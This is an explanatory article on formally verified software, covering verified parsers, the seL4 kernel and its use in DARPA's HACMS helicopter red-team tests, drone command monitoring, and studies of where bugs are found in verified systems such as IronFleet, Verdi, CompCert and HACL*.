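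A small program, also verified with PulseParse, checks signatures in COSE, a standard for signed and encrypted CBOR messages, using cryptography from HACL*. Its theorem covers the parser and the cryptography together. If the program returns a payload, the message contains a valid signature for that payload under the given key. A second version, which calls the generated C and OpenSSL from unverified code, has no such theorem. Parsing a message took 2.4 microseconds, while checking the signature took more than 50 in either version, so a slower parser would hardly affect the total time.

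Vest, a parser generator for Rust, is designed to shorten proof times. Its *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025) states that the proofs for each format finish within seconds, whereas EverParse's take several hours. Developers can therefore check a changed format almost immediately. In *Vest*, Cai, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested the generator on Bitcoin blocks, TLS 1.3 handshake messages and WebAssembly programs. Its parsers were about as fast as handwritten, unverified Rust code, or faster. They also resist basic timing attacks, which matters when a message contains secrets. However, Vest's documentation describes it as a research project, so it does not yet have a record like EverParse's in Azure.

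### When the description is wrong

All these tools prove that the code matches the format description, so the parser will contain any error in the description. The 3D description allows 64 bytes of text. If the file server's display code has room for only 32, a message with 50 bytes of text passes the check and overflows the display buffer, even though the parser's theorem is true.

*3DGen* (2024), which uses AI to help write 3D descriptions, notes that people still have to audit them. The descriptions for Virtual Switch, which the engineers had to work out from existing code, took 18 months. Differential testing against the old parsers could reveal accidental differences, but not a mistake that the old and new parsers shared. Another tool now generates test messages from a 3D description so engineers can see what the description permits.

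A published standard can also contain a faulty format description. The COSE standard defines its messages in English and adds a description in CDDL, a language for CBOR formats. Ramananandro and colleagues found two disagreements between the English and the CDDL. The English text forbids headers 5 and 6 from appearing together, but the CDDL allowed it. The CDDL description also relied on a reading of optional fields that the language's rules do not support. The researchers corrected both errors before generating their parser. If they had used the published CDDL unchanged, a verified parser could have accepted messages that the standard forbids.

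## Can a verified kernel protect a vehicle full of unverified software?

Verified parsers and ciphers usually share memory with the program around them, so a bug elsewhere in that program can still corrupt their data. An operating-system kernel, by contrast, controls which memory each program can use. The processor enforces these restrictions by interrupting any program that tries to access other memory. A proof about the kernel can therefore establish limits on what other programs do, even if those programs are unverified and an attacker controls them.

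seL4 is a microkernel, which contains only the parts of an operating system that need full control of the processor. Drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as ordinary programs. This leaves about 10,000 lines of C, few enough to verify. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, compared with about 20 for the proofs and the tools behind them. Verification did not make it slow. Sending a message from one program to another took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified microkernel.

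### What the kernel's proofs cover

Programs on seL4 need a capability for everything they do outside their own memory. A capability refers to an object, such as a communication channel or a block of memory, and carries rights to use it. The kernel stores all capabilities, so a program cannot forge one. Suppose a camera program has a capability to send messages to a navigation program but none to stop it. The kernel will allow the messages but reject any request from the camera program to stop the navigation program.

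Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe what the team proved. The basic theorem is the functional correctness of the kernel's C code. Further theorems concern the system's access policy, a list of the authority each component has over the others:

- Authority confinement: no component ever gains more authority than the policy gives it.
- Integrity: no component can change data that the policy does not let it change.
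- Confidentiality: no component can learn about another's data or activity without permission.

In the example, integrity means that the camera program can affect the navigation program only by delivering a message. It can wake the navigation program and fill its incoming message buffer, but it cannot alter the stored route.

These theorems hold whatever the programs do, including any sequence of requests they make to the kernel. The copy routine was safe only if its callers passed a length of 64 or less, but seL4's theorems don't require the programs it runs to meet any such condition. They do depend on how engineers set up the system. The seL4 project explains that integrity doesn't help if engineers have given two components that are meant to be isolated write access to each other. Confidentiality has stricter conditions and does not cover timing leaks. Some versions of the kernel also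 lack some of the proofs.

*seL4 Enforces Integrity*, which presents the proofs of integrity and authority confinement, points out that integrity can also support proofs about systems built on the kernel. If nothing else can write to a component's memory, an engineer can prove facts about that component without examining the rest of the software.

### Boeing's helicopter in 2013

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) in 2012 to test whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. Its aircraft team included Boeing, Rockwell Collins, Galois, the University of Minnesota and the Australian group behind seL4. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, this part of the program cost $18 million over four and a half years. The team developed its methods on a small quadcopter, then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned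 Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself but carries a safety pilot during tests.

The helicopter has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and controls the aircraft's motion. The mission computer communicates with the ground station, manages the camera and sends navigation commands to the flight computer. Its original software was 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux and had no strong internal barriers.

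DARPA hired professional attackers, called the Red Team, and gave them the documents and source code. DARPA's *HACMS* says Boeing's engineers were confident that nobody could hack the helicopter. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* reports that in 2013 the Red Team hacked it within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory errors in third-party components. They could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose. The quadcopter was no harder to attack. The Red Team connected to it in flight, told it to ignore its operator and crashed the operator's computer.

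### Four steps to a retrofit

Rewriting all the software would have been too expensive, so the team looked for a way to keep most of it. Klein and colleagues describe the method in four steps, using a slightly simplified version of the helicopter.

Boeing's engineers first moved the whole mission system, including Linux, into one virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, because an attacker who broke into the software would still control all of it. But the engineers now had a kernel that could isolate parts of the system from each other.

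They then divided the software among several virtual machines. One handled communication with the ground station and another handled navigation by camera, while a small separate component gave both access to the network. The engineers had to add channels between the pieces and keep them narrow, since an attacker in one piece can use any channel that leads out of it. Smaller pieces give stronger isolation but need more redesign and spend more time exchanging messages.

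In the third step, the team replaced the most important virtual machine with components that run directly on seL4. This removed a copy of Linux, and all its possible bugs, from the critical part of the system. The team rewrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management code in Ivory, a language that compiles to C but rules out memory errors. For example, Ivory has no pointer arithmetic, and its arrays have fixed lengths. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine because the benefit of rewriting it did not justify the work.

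Finally, the team considered what an attacker could do by taking over each component. The network component was ordinary C, partly from existing libraries, and might well have had bugs. An attacker who controlled it could alter or inject packets but could not forge a command, because the ground station encrypted and authenticated its messages. This argument assumes the cryptography is correct, but Ivory only prevents memory errors in the cryptographic code and does not prove that it computes the right results.

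The flight computer kept VxWorks, an unverified commercial operating system. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the flight computer communicated with the outside world only through the mission computer. The flight computer therefore depended on the mission computer's verified kernel, and on the mission software above that kernel sending sensible instructions.

### From a diagram to tens of thousands of objects

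The security argument begins with a diagram of a few components, such as the camera and the mission manager, connected by arrows. seL4 instead manages threads, memory pages, channels and capabilities, and Klein and colleagues say that a system of this size contains tens of thousands of these. If one capability mistakenly gives the camera's virtual machine write access to a page of the mission manager's memory, the actual access policy allows the write, so the kernel will permit it and every theorem about the kernel will still be true. Engineers could easily miss such an error if they configured the system by hand.

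The team built a tool called CAmkES to do this work. An engineer describes the components and then writes a line for each connection, such as:

```
connection seL4RPCCall report(from camera.out, to manager.in);
```

This line lets the camera component call a function in the mission manager. CAmkES generates the glue code, which packs the function's arguments into a message, sends it through the kernel and unpacks it on the other side. It also generates a list, in a language called capDL, of every object and capability that should exist when the system starts. After the computer boots, the first program to run, called the initializer, creates everything on the list.

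CAmkES also generates proofs about its output. One proof shows that calling the generated function has the same effect as calling the mission manager's function directly. Another groups the objects in the capDL list by component and shows that the authority between groups matches the connections in the engineer's description. The stray write permission would add a link missing from that description, so the proof would fail. Because each system gets its own proofs, nobody has to trust CAmkES itself to be free of bugs.

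The proofs still had gaps in 2018. The team had proved the glue code for function calls between components, but not for shared memory or simple notifications. The proof about the initializer covered a detailed model of that program, not its code. The helicopter's engineers also used a tool called Trusted Build to generate the system from a higher-level model of the architecture, and most of that tool had no proof.

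The largest gap is between the architecture and the claim people care about, such as that only authenticated commands reach the flight computer. The proofs establish which components can communicate, but an informal argument has to show that this arrangement and the behavior of the cryptography component together make the claim true. Klein and colleagues believe a complete theorem is feasible, but say their method suits only properties that the architecture can enforce. It works well for keeping a key inside one component, but is less useful if connections change while the system runs or if the property depends on many large components behaving correctly.

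### An attacker inside the camera

In February 2017 the modified helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, and the Red Team attacked it in flight.

McKenna (2017), in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, describes one attack that began with an infected device in the USB port that normally held a drive for recording flight data. On the original software, the virus infected the data-logging program, then spread to the camera's control software and made the camera fold away. Without the camera for guidance, the helicopter had to abandon its mission. In the new version, the logger and the camera software ran in separate virtual machines, so the virus could not spread beyond the logger.

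The other attack started from the camera software, as if a supplier had delivered it with malware inside. The Red Team had root access to the camera's virtual machine, which gave them full control of its copy of Linux. They tried to change the helicopter's route and make it enter airspace that was off limits for the test. The table shows an attacker's path from this starting point through the architecture.

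| What the attacker tries | What stands in the way | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the camera's Linux | Nothing | The Red Team started with full control |
| Overwrite the mission manager's memory | seL4 | Integrity theorem |
| Read the encryption keys | seL4 | Confidentiality theorem, if the set-up meets its stricter conditions |
| Obtain new capabilities | seL4 | Authority confinement theorem |
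| Use a capability granted by mistake | The generated access rights | Proof for CAmkES's output, but not for most of Trusted Build |
| Crash the mission manager with a malformed message | Ivory | Memory safety, without proof that the code handles the message correctly |
| Send false but well-formed data | The mission manager's checks | No proof that the checks are sufficient |
| Make the helicopter leave its permitted area | A geofence, which overrides other commands | Proof of correctness against a written specification |

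The first theorems in the table also assume that the camera's hardware cannot write directly to other components' memory, so engineers have to prevent such writes separately.

The attack failed, and the helicopter completed its flight without the pilot touching the controls. Fisher and colleagues describe an earlier and longer test, in which the Red Team had six weeks with root access to the Linux partition. They could destroy the camera software but could not break out of the partition or disrupt the flight.

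Sending false data is the hardest of these attacks to stop. The camera can lock onto a point on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the helicopter then circles over that point. A compromised camera could report coordinates a kilometer from the real point. The message would have the right format and arrive through a permitted channel, so neither seL4 nor Ivory would block it. The mission manager could reject an impossible position, but it might not be able to tell that a plausible one was wrong. The geofence would at least keep the helicopter inside its permitted area, if the geofence's specification described that area and the aircraft's movements well enough.

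### What the Red Team still found

*The Fracture Project* (2017), the Red Team's final report from Draper Laboratory, supports the central claim about isolation. In the final verified components, the Red Team found no memory corruption, no arithmetic faults and no way to break the isolation. But the vehicles still had vulnerabilities, according to the report.

Some specifications did not capture what people wanted. The Red Team got one aircraft to violate its geofence. They also made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its software used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. Communications were a bigger problem. The Red Team found a critical vulnerability in the new vehicles corresponding to nearly every critical weakness in the original vehicles' communications security. DARPA had decided early on to leave many aspects of communications security out of the program's scope.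 For instance, an early version of the quadcopter's communication code allowed an attacker to record a valid message and send it again, which memory safety does not prevent.

Draper Laboratory also found that people who were not experts in the tools sometimes thought they had stronger guarantees than they did. This matters because one of the program's main achievements was that Boeing's engineers, rather than verification researchers, did most of the work on the helicopter.

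Other accounts are more favorable. Cofer and colleagues say that the Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft, and DARPA says that nobody has hacked the system to this day. These statements are hard to reconcile with the Red Team's report unless they exclude communications and faulty specifications. That report also covers ground vehicles and does not identify which vehicle had each communications flaw. There is strong evidence that isolation held, but much weaker evidence that the vehicles as a whole were secure.

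### Checking what crosses the boundary

HACMS produced research prototypes, and later reports of its use do not necessarily describe deployments. DARPA says it has applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, but Fisher and colleagues describe studies of this kind as reports on which technologies might help, some with a proof of concept. Products have, however, used the seL4 kernel itself for more than a decade.

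A later DARPA project, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), dealt with some of the weaknesses in the HACMS approach, including harmful data sent through permitted channels. In *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022) present a set of tools called BriefCASE and use it to design a surveillance drone. The drone's flight planner is old, unverified software that runs in a Linux virtual machine. A waypoint manager turns the flight plans into instructions for the flight computer.

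The waypoint manager's contract assumes that plans are well formed and avoid forbidden zones, but the planner guarantees neither. A tool called AGREE detects this mismatch by checking whether each component's guarantees satisfy the assumptions of the next. The engineer therefore inserts a filter that blocks badly formed plans and a monitor that detects plans that enter forbidden zones. Both can accept any input, so the planner does not have to be reliable.

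This design works only if the filter is correct and the planner cannot bypass it. BriefCASE generates the filter's code from its contract, with a proof that extends to the machine code. Another tool proves that the CAmkES configuration includes every connection in the drone's architecture and no others. seL4 then enforces those connections while the drone runs. The monitor still catches only what its contract describes, so a pointless route through permitted airspace would pass.

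Engineers at Collins Aerospace (formerly Rockwell Collins) then tried the tools on the avionics of the CH-47F, a military transport helicopter. They had no experience with formal methods, although the researchers helped them write the specifications. Their system let crew and soldiers connect wireless tablets to the cockpit network through a protected gateway. They finished on time and within budget, but they demonstrated the system in a laboratory. The seL4 developers had not updated the proofs for the processors involved, and the engineers had to write some of the gateway's network code by hand.

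### A mission system in simulation

In September 2025 Collins reported a first step toward using seL4 in a current product line. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes RapidEdge, software that lets several drones cooperate on a mission with little human help. The engineers ran RapidEdge unmodified in a Linux virtual machine on seL4. It controlled a simulated surveillance mission from a real circuit board, and the drones behaved as they had in an earlier flight without seL4.

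RapidEdge needs several processor cores to run at full speed, but seL4's multicore support was still in development, so the engineers ran two of RapidEdge's applications on other computers. Cofer lists isolation and a single exposed interface among the security benefits of running RapidEdge in a virtual machine. However, this is only the first step of the HACMS retrofit, and that step alone added no security to Boeing's helicopter. An attacker who broke into RapidEdge would still control all the mission software in its virtual machine. Collins planned to add firewalls, a behavior monitor and possibly several virtual machines later, which would give the isolation more to protect.

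### Valid commands that crash a drone

The HACMS team assumed that any command from an authorized user was legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft. This made sense for a military helicopter whose operators might need to do unusual things, but it leaves the aircraft unprotected against a disgruntled employee or an attacker who has taken over the ground station.

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) studies commands that are valid but harmful. For example, ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot, should open a drone's parachute only if the drone is not climbing. Earlier researchers found that it did not enforce this rule, so an attacker could open the parachute during a climb. A program called DATUM can check each command against such rules before the autopilot receives it, but an attacker who controls the drone's network software could send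 commands around DATUM. Amorim and Taylor's team therefore used seL4 to put the network software in one virtual machine, and DATUM and the autopilot in another, so that every command from the network has to pass through DATUM.

They tested three kinds of attack, and DATUM detected all of them. This shows that the approach can work, but the researchers had written rules for those particular attacks. They also measured the delay in delivering messages to two autopilots in simulation:

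| Set-up | ArduPilot | PX4 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux only | 3.4 ms | 1.0 ms |
| With seL4 isolation | 3.8 ms | 6.7 ms |
| With isolation and DATUM | 4.1 ms | 6.9 ms |

Checking the commands added only about a quarter of a millisecond. Isolation slowed PX4 much more, partly because the virtual machines waste time repeatedly checking for new messages. Amorim and colleagues report that operators could still control the drones reliably, but the tests did not include a physical drone.

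The rules can be hard to write. PX4 lets the ground station raise the limit on how fast a drone may tilt forward or back from the default of 220 degrees per second to as much as 1,800. With certain other settings, a rate of 221 is enough to cause a crash. The researchers suggest a rule that compares the new limit with a product of three other settings, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. One of those settings is zero by default, so the product is also zero, and the rule, taken literally, would reject every positive limit, including the default of 220. The rule is only an illustration, but a monitor that enforced it perfectly would block safe commands. Even a sensible rule can be wrong in an emergency, since a skilled pilot might open the parachute early to avoid a head-on collision.

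## Where have bugs been found in systems with verified parts?

In DARPA's test vehicles, the Red Team could not break the kernel's isolation, but they found flaws in communications and in specifications. Researchers who searched distributed systems, compilers and cryptographic libraries for bugs similarly found most of them in unverified code next to the verified part. They found a few in specifications and proof tools, where an error can leave a proof worthless without anyone noticing.

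The most detailed study, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), examined three research systems with verified protocols and found 16 bugs. Distributed systems like these keep copies of the same data on several computers so that the service survives if one fails. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages and agreeing on changes. These protocols are hard to implement because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all, and a computer can crash between any two steps.

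| System | Lines of code and proof | Bugs in glue code | Bugs in specifications | Bugs in verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 34,000 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 54,000 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 20,000 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports no protocol bugs in the three systems it covers, although the researchers looked for them specifically and spent more than eight months searching. They read the code, ran the servers while another program disrupted the network and the disk, and checked each system for bugs found in the others or in unverified systems. The developers confirmed the problems the researchers reported, although IronFleet's developers did not agree that one of them was a bug. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three, which may explain why its glue code had no bugs.

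### Half a request

Verdi's server received requests over TCP, which delivers bytes in order but does not mark where one message ends and the next begins. Each read returns whatever has arrived so far. Verdi's glue code read once and treated the result as a complete request.

Suppose a client sends a 2,000-byte request, which crosses the network in two packets. If the server reads when only the first packet has arrived, it gets part of the request, fails to decode it and crashes. A developer who tests with short requests on one computer might never see this happen. The fix is to save the bytes until the request is complete, much as HACL*'s verified streaming layer saves bytes until it has a full block. The equivalent code in Verdi was in the unverified part.

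Other bugs in the glue code came from wrong assumptions about the network or the disk. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, which can lose or repeat packets. If an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and could overwrite a newer value. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. If a Verdi server could not open its snapshot when it restarted, it continued as if none existed. A temporary shortage of memory could thus make the server start with no data and return wrong answers without warning.

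Nine of the 11 bugs that the study classes as glue code could make a server crash or hang. This is a serious weakness in systems whose purpose is to keep a service running, but the proofs for Verdi and Chapar were not meant to show that servers would keep responding.

### A crash in code generated from verified source

One of Verdi's crashes is harder to blame on glue code. When a server has been offline, the leader, the server that coordinates the others, works out which log entries it has missed. In Verdi, a verified function did this by going through the log and calling itself once for each missing entry. Each call uses some of the stack, an area of memory with a fixed limit, until the calls inside it have finished. If the server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the leader ran out of stack and crashed. Another server could then take over as leader, try to bring the same server up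 to date and crash too. This could repeat until the whole service was down.

Verdi's developers had proved the function correct in Coq and translated it to OCaml, an ordinary programming language. Coq's mathematics has no stack that can run out, so the theorem that the function returns the right list holds for logs of any length but does not rule out the crash. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this bug to the runtime and count it with the glue code. Their finding of no bugs in verified components therefore depends partly on this classification, since the function that crashed came from verified source. PulseParse's developers made sure that their CBOR parser had no recursive functions to avoid exhausting the stack.

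Two other bugs hid the stack overflow until they were fixed. A server that had missed about 200 requests could crash because the reply was too big for its buffer. At about 2,500 missed requests, the leader could not send the reply at all and stopped responding to clients.

### Seven lines fewer, and the proof still passes

The disputed bug was in IronFleet's specification. Suppose a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter, the server does so, and the network loses the reply. The client cannot tell whether the request arrived, so it sends the request again. The server should recognize the repeated request and not add 1 a second time.

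IronFleet's server checked for duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. The researchers disabled the check by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of IronFleet's example counter program and proved that a single request could leave the counter at any value.

The developers replied that they already knew about this. The specification aimed at linearizability, meaning that the system behaves as if one computer handled the requests one at a time. As they understood it, a linearizable system may carry out a request twice, and the application could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear. The server they had written worked correctly, so no user would have seen a fault. But if a programmer later broke the duplicate detection by accident, the proofs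 would not reveal it. An application developer who took "linearizable" to mean that each request is carried out only once would also expect a guarantee that the proofs did not provide.

Chapar's specification bug was simpler. An example program was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post about a new photo could also see the photo. Instead, it checked again for the post, which it had already found, so the check could never fail.

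### A build tool that accepted false programs

IronFleet's developers used a program called NuBuild to run the verifier, Dafny, on each source file. NuBuild read Dafny's output and stopped if it contained an error. Dafny relies on the solver Z3, and when Z3 crashed, Dafny printed a summary listing no errors, followed by a message about the crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary, so it reported success.

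The IronFleet package also contained a 64-bit version of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 failed to start. With both faults present, NuBuild accepted and built every program without a warning, including one with a false assertion. A temporary memory shortage on one machine could have had the same effect and would have been even harder to notice. The fix made NuBuild check for the crash message before the summary.

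In another case, when a user interrupted Dafny on Linux or macOS, it reported that it had verified the files without errors. All of these faults were in the code that starts the prover and reports its answer, not in the code that checks proofs. They did not make IronFleet's servers misbehave, but someone who relies on a proof needs to know that the checker ran, as well as that it is mathematically sound.

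### Where the researchers looked

Fonseca and colleagues report that the parts where they found bugs typically have only a few hundred lines. If Verdi's glue code had 500 lines, for example, its seven bugs (not counting the stack overflow) would be about one per 70 lines. Glue code this short takes little time to review and test, so it is a good place to focus effort.

The researchers excluded bugs in the operating system and the hardware, which are also part of the trusted computing base, so their finding that the bugs were where verified and unverified code meet partly reflects where they looked. But they did deliberately search the protocols, so their failure to find bugs there is good evidence that the proofs worked, though one team's search of three systems can't rule out every mistake.

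The three systems were also research prototypes. Their developers wanted to show that they could verify a distributed protocol, and each team wrote its own glue code. In a product with thousands of users, someone would probably have reported the half-read request within days. The number of bugs found is therefore a poor estimate of the number in a mature product, but bugs could arise in the same ways in any system that makes the same assumptions.

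To see what verification could do for products, the researchers sampled 555 bug reports from one year of work on four unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Twelve were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system, which suggests that proofs like IronFleet's and Verdi's prevent mistakes that good programmers make. But a perfect proof of the protocol would have left about 98% of the reported bugs in place, although protocol bugs may do more damage than most. Of the rest, 230 were in the code that stores data on each machine and 160 were in management tools, and the verified prototypes lacked many of these features. The researchers warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs in the verified and unverified systems, because the products had far more features and users.

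### Testing what a proof assumes

The researchers turned their tests into a toolkit called PK, which tests what the verified code relies on, not the verified code itself. For Verdi, three small programs replace the verified protocol. They check that messages between servers arrive intact, that messages between clients and servers arrive intact, and that the log survives a restart. While they run, a fuzzer intercepts calls to the operating system and produces behavior that it permits but rarely shows, such as duplicating a packet, writing only part of a record before a crash, or returning an error for no reason.

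PK tests the verification tools by giving them programs they should reject and setting up conditions in which they should report failure. Such a simple test would have exposed the fault in NuBuild on the first run.

Specifications are harder to test because there is usually nothing more authoritative to compare them with. PK uses negative testing, which breaks the implementation on purpose and runs the proofs again. If they still pass, the specification does not require whatever the change removed. The tool randomly alters part of a condition, prevents an update to a data structure or removes a statement. In three IronFleet functions, it needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find changes that disabled duplicate detection and still passed verification. The numbers are high partly because IronFleet describes the protocol at two levels, and a change has to match at both. Developers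 also have to choose which functions to test and decide whether each surviving change matters, since some may remove only an optimization.

PK detected 13 of the 16 bugs. It missed the stack overflow, the misleading report after an interruption and the faulty check in Chapar's example program. The researchers designed PK after finding these bugs, so the figure does not show what share of unknown bugs it would find in another system.

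### Six CPU-years against a compiler

CompCert is a better test of whether the pattern holds outside research prototypes, because it is a mature compiler with commercial releases. It has also been tested with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes the method, called differential testing. Several compilers translate the same program, and each compiled version prints a number that summarizes its final data. If one number differs from the rest, the compiler that produced that version is probably wrong.

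The method works only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning. The standard lists 191 situations, such as reading past the end of an array, in which a program may do anything. Csmith has to avoid all of them, because otherwise two correct compilers could produce programs that behave differently. In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at least once.

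CompCert was among them. One function that it translated wrongly was:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0. If a compiler treats −1 as an unsigned 32-bit integer, it becomes 4,294,967,295 and the comparison becomes false. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which prepares the source code for the verified part. The verified part then correctly translated a program that the front end had already changed.

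Two more bugs involved the model of the processor. On PowerPC, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number, so the minimum is −32,768. CompCert's specification of the instruction did not include this limit. The assembler, which turns textual instructions into machine code, rejected the instruction, so nobody got a faulty program.

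CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover these conversions between integer types. Yang and colleagues then spent about six CPU-years testing the new version and found no case where it generated wrong code. Every other compiler they tested did generate wrong code. This is strong evidence, but the tests did not cover floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamically allocated memory, because Csmith did not generate them.

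Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and again found no wrong code. GCC, with its optimizations turned off, made one mistake in the first million and none in the second, and LLVM's C compiler made none. CompCert's advantage was that it also optimized the code, and Regehr expected GCC and LLVM to make a few mistakes if they did the same. Xavier Leroy, CompCert's original developer, replied that Csmith had also found internal errors that stopped the new versions. Such errors are consistent with CompCert's theorem, which applies only when the compiler finishes.

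### Registers that the proof believed were safe

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews the bugs found since then in CompCert and two extended versions of it. None was in the verified parts. Two were in the front end, and a few were in the descriptions of what instructions do. Most were in the last stage, where unverified code expands some instructions into several and prints them as text. In one of the extended versions, this code printed "and" for the rare instruction "nand", which gives the opposite result. In CompCert itself, an error in the code for copying a block of memory produced wrong programs on four types of processor.

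One group of bugs in CompCert's specification did no damage at the time but could have made a later proof misleading. A processor keeps the values it is working on in registers. The specification lists which registers each operation overwrites, so that the rest of the compiler doesn't keep anything important there. These lists were incomplete for several processors, but the programs still worked because CompCert happened not to use the registers missing from the lists for lasting values.

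Suppose a developer had then added a common optimization in which a function that calls no other functions leaves its return address in a register instead of saving it to memory. If an operation inside the function overwrites that register, and the specification does not list the overwrite, the function returns to the wrong place. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that every proof about the new optimization would have passed. As with IronFleet's duplicate detection, the existing code was correct, but the specification was too weak to prevent a later change from breaking it.

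*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* reports no bugs caused by the translation from Coq to OCaml, or by the axioms that connect the two, although academic researchers pay a lot of attention to these. It also argues that a faulty proof checker is unlikely to do much harm by accident. Coq has had about one critical bug a year, but someone would have to trigger it unintentionally, fail to notice and end up with a false theorem about the compiler. The paper recommends increasing ordinary testing of the code that prints instructions. Its list contains only bugs that somebody noticed, and errors in rarely used instructions can go undetected for years.

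### Nine years of HACL*

HACL* has been in products since 2017, so users have tested it on many more machines than its developers could. Bhargavan, one of the developers, described its bugs in February 2026. The developers twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the C stubs, the hand-written support code that comes with KaRaMeL, even though the stubs have only about 1,800 lines, a little over 1% of the size of the generated code.

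Some of these bugs concerned the order of bytes. Most current processors store the number 1 in four bytes as `01 00 00 00`, but others store it as `00 00 00 01`. A cryptographic standard prescribes one order, so the code must rearrange the bytes on processors that use the other. If a stub gets this wrong, the verified code performs the correct computation on the wrong number. Users found such bugs on platforms that the developers' automatic tests did not cover.

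Bhargavan says that large verified components have remained free of bugs in several projects, and that the known bugs in libcrux were also in unverified code. This is true if a bug is a departure from the specification. But HACL* specifications were wrong twice, and each time verified code had to change as well, which its users would reasonably have called a bug. Bhargavan, who helped write the library, does not identify the algorithms, say how serious the mistakes were, or give a total for the bugs in the stubs. Even so, two known specification errors in nine years is a good record for code that many people have had reason to examine.

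### Did anyone prove that HMAC releases its memory?

In October 2025, Python's maintainers fixed a memory leak in HACL*'s HMAC code, which Python had adopted that April. According to CPython's issue 140120, somebody ran Python's HMAC tests with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors, including leaks. Its report pointed to the HACL* function that computes the final authentication code. The maintainers fixed the leak by updating to a corrected version of HACL*, which suggests that the fault was in the library and not in Python's glue code. A server that computed many of these codes could have slowly used up its memory, but only if it was using HACL*'s HMAC and not OpenSSL's.

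A memory leak does not violate any of the properties that the CPython (2025) repository lists for HACL*, including memory safety. The "Low* core libraries" chapter of the F* manual contains a small function that allocates an array and never frees it, and F* accepts the function.

*Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* states that HACL*'s developers could not prove the absence of leaks in the streaming layer, and calls this a fundamental limitation of Low*. The paper dates from 2021, four years before Python adopted the HMAC code, and does not discuss that code, but a limitation of the language should apply to anything written in it. The one exception is that F* can prove that a function never allocates memory from the heap, where memory stays in use until the program releases it. Such a function cannot leak, but the HMAC function evidently did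 allocate heap memory. Almost certainly, then, nobody had proved that the function released its memory, and the leak does not contradict any theorem about HACL*.

According to a comment in Python's HMAC module, anyone who chooses the HACL* version is assumed to want a formally verified implementation. A programmer who reads "formally verified" could easily expect the proof to cover leaks, but it excludes them. The 2021 paper had left leaks to code review and standard tools. The Clang compiler setting it suggested detects uninitialized memory rather than leaks, but a related tool found this leak about six months after the code entered Python.

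## How can an outsider tell what has been proved?

A programmer has to read a project's documents to learn what "formally verified" covers, and those documents can be wrong. In 2026 a critic of two cryptographic libraries written in Rust found that a status file listed proofs as complete when the build was skipping them.

The libraries are libcrux and hpke-rs, which implements HPKE. Both come from Cryspen, which some sources call CE Labs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reported thirteen vulnerabilities in them, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi has a commercial interest in the dispute, since Symbolic Software, the firm Kobeissi runs, sells security audits and released a competitor to hpke-rs in May 2026. But anyone can check the findings, which concern particular lines of public code, and Cryspen has fixed most of the bugs in the code that runs.

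### Messages that would not decrypt

Signal, the messaging app, uses libcrux in its post-quantum ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys that protect a conversation. The ratchet relies on ML-KEM, whose keys and ciphertexts are long, so Signal sends them in pieces. Signal's *The ML-KEM Braid Protocol* explains that a phone can compute the first part of a ciphertext before it has the other person's whole public key. Signal therefore needed an interface that does the calculation in stages, which Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* calls a novel requirement.

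Libcrux contains several versions of ML-KEM for different processors. These versions handled byte order inconsistently, so one could misread a number that another had written. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of Kobeissi's paper, the inconsistency affected the staged interface, and Signal users on several operating systems had decryption failures until the developers fixed it. Kobeissi classes the faulty code as unverified. But Cryspen's article calls its ML-KEM implementation formally verified for functional correctness just before it introduces the staged interface, so a reader could easily think the proof covered both.

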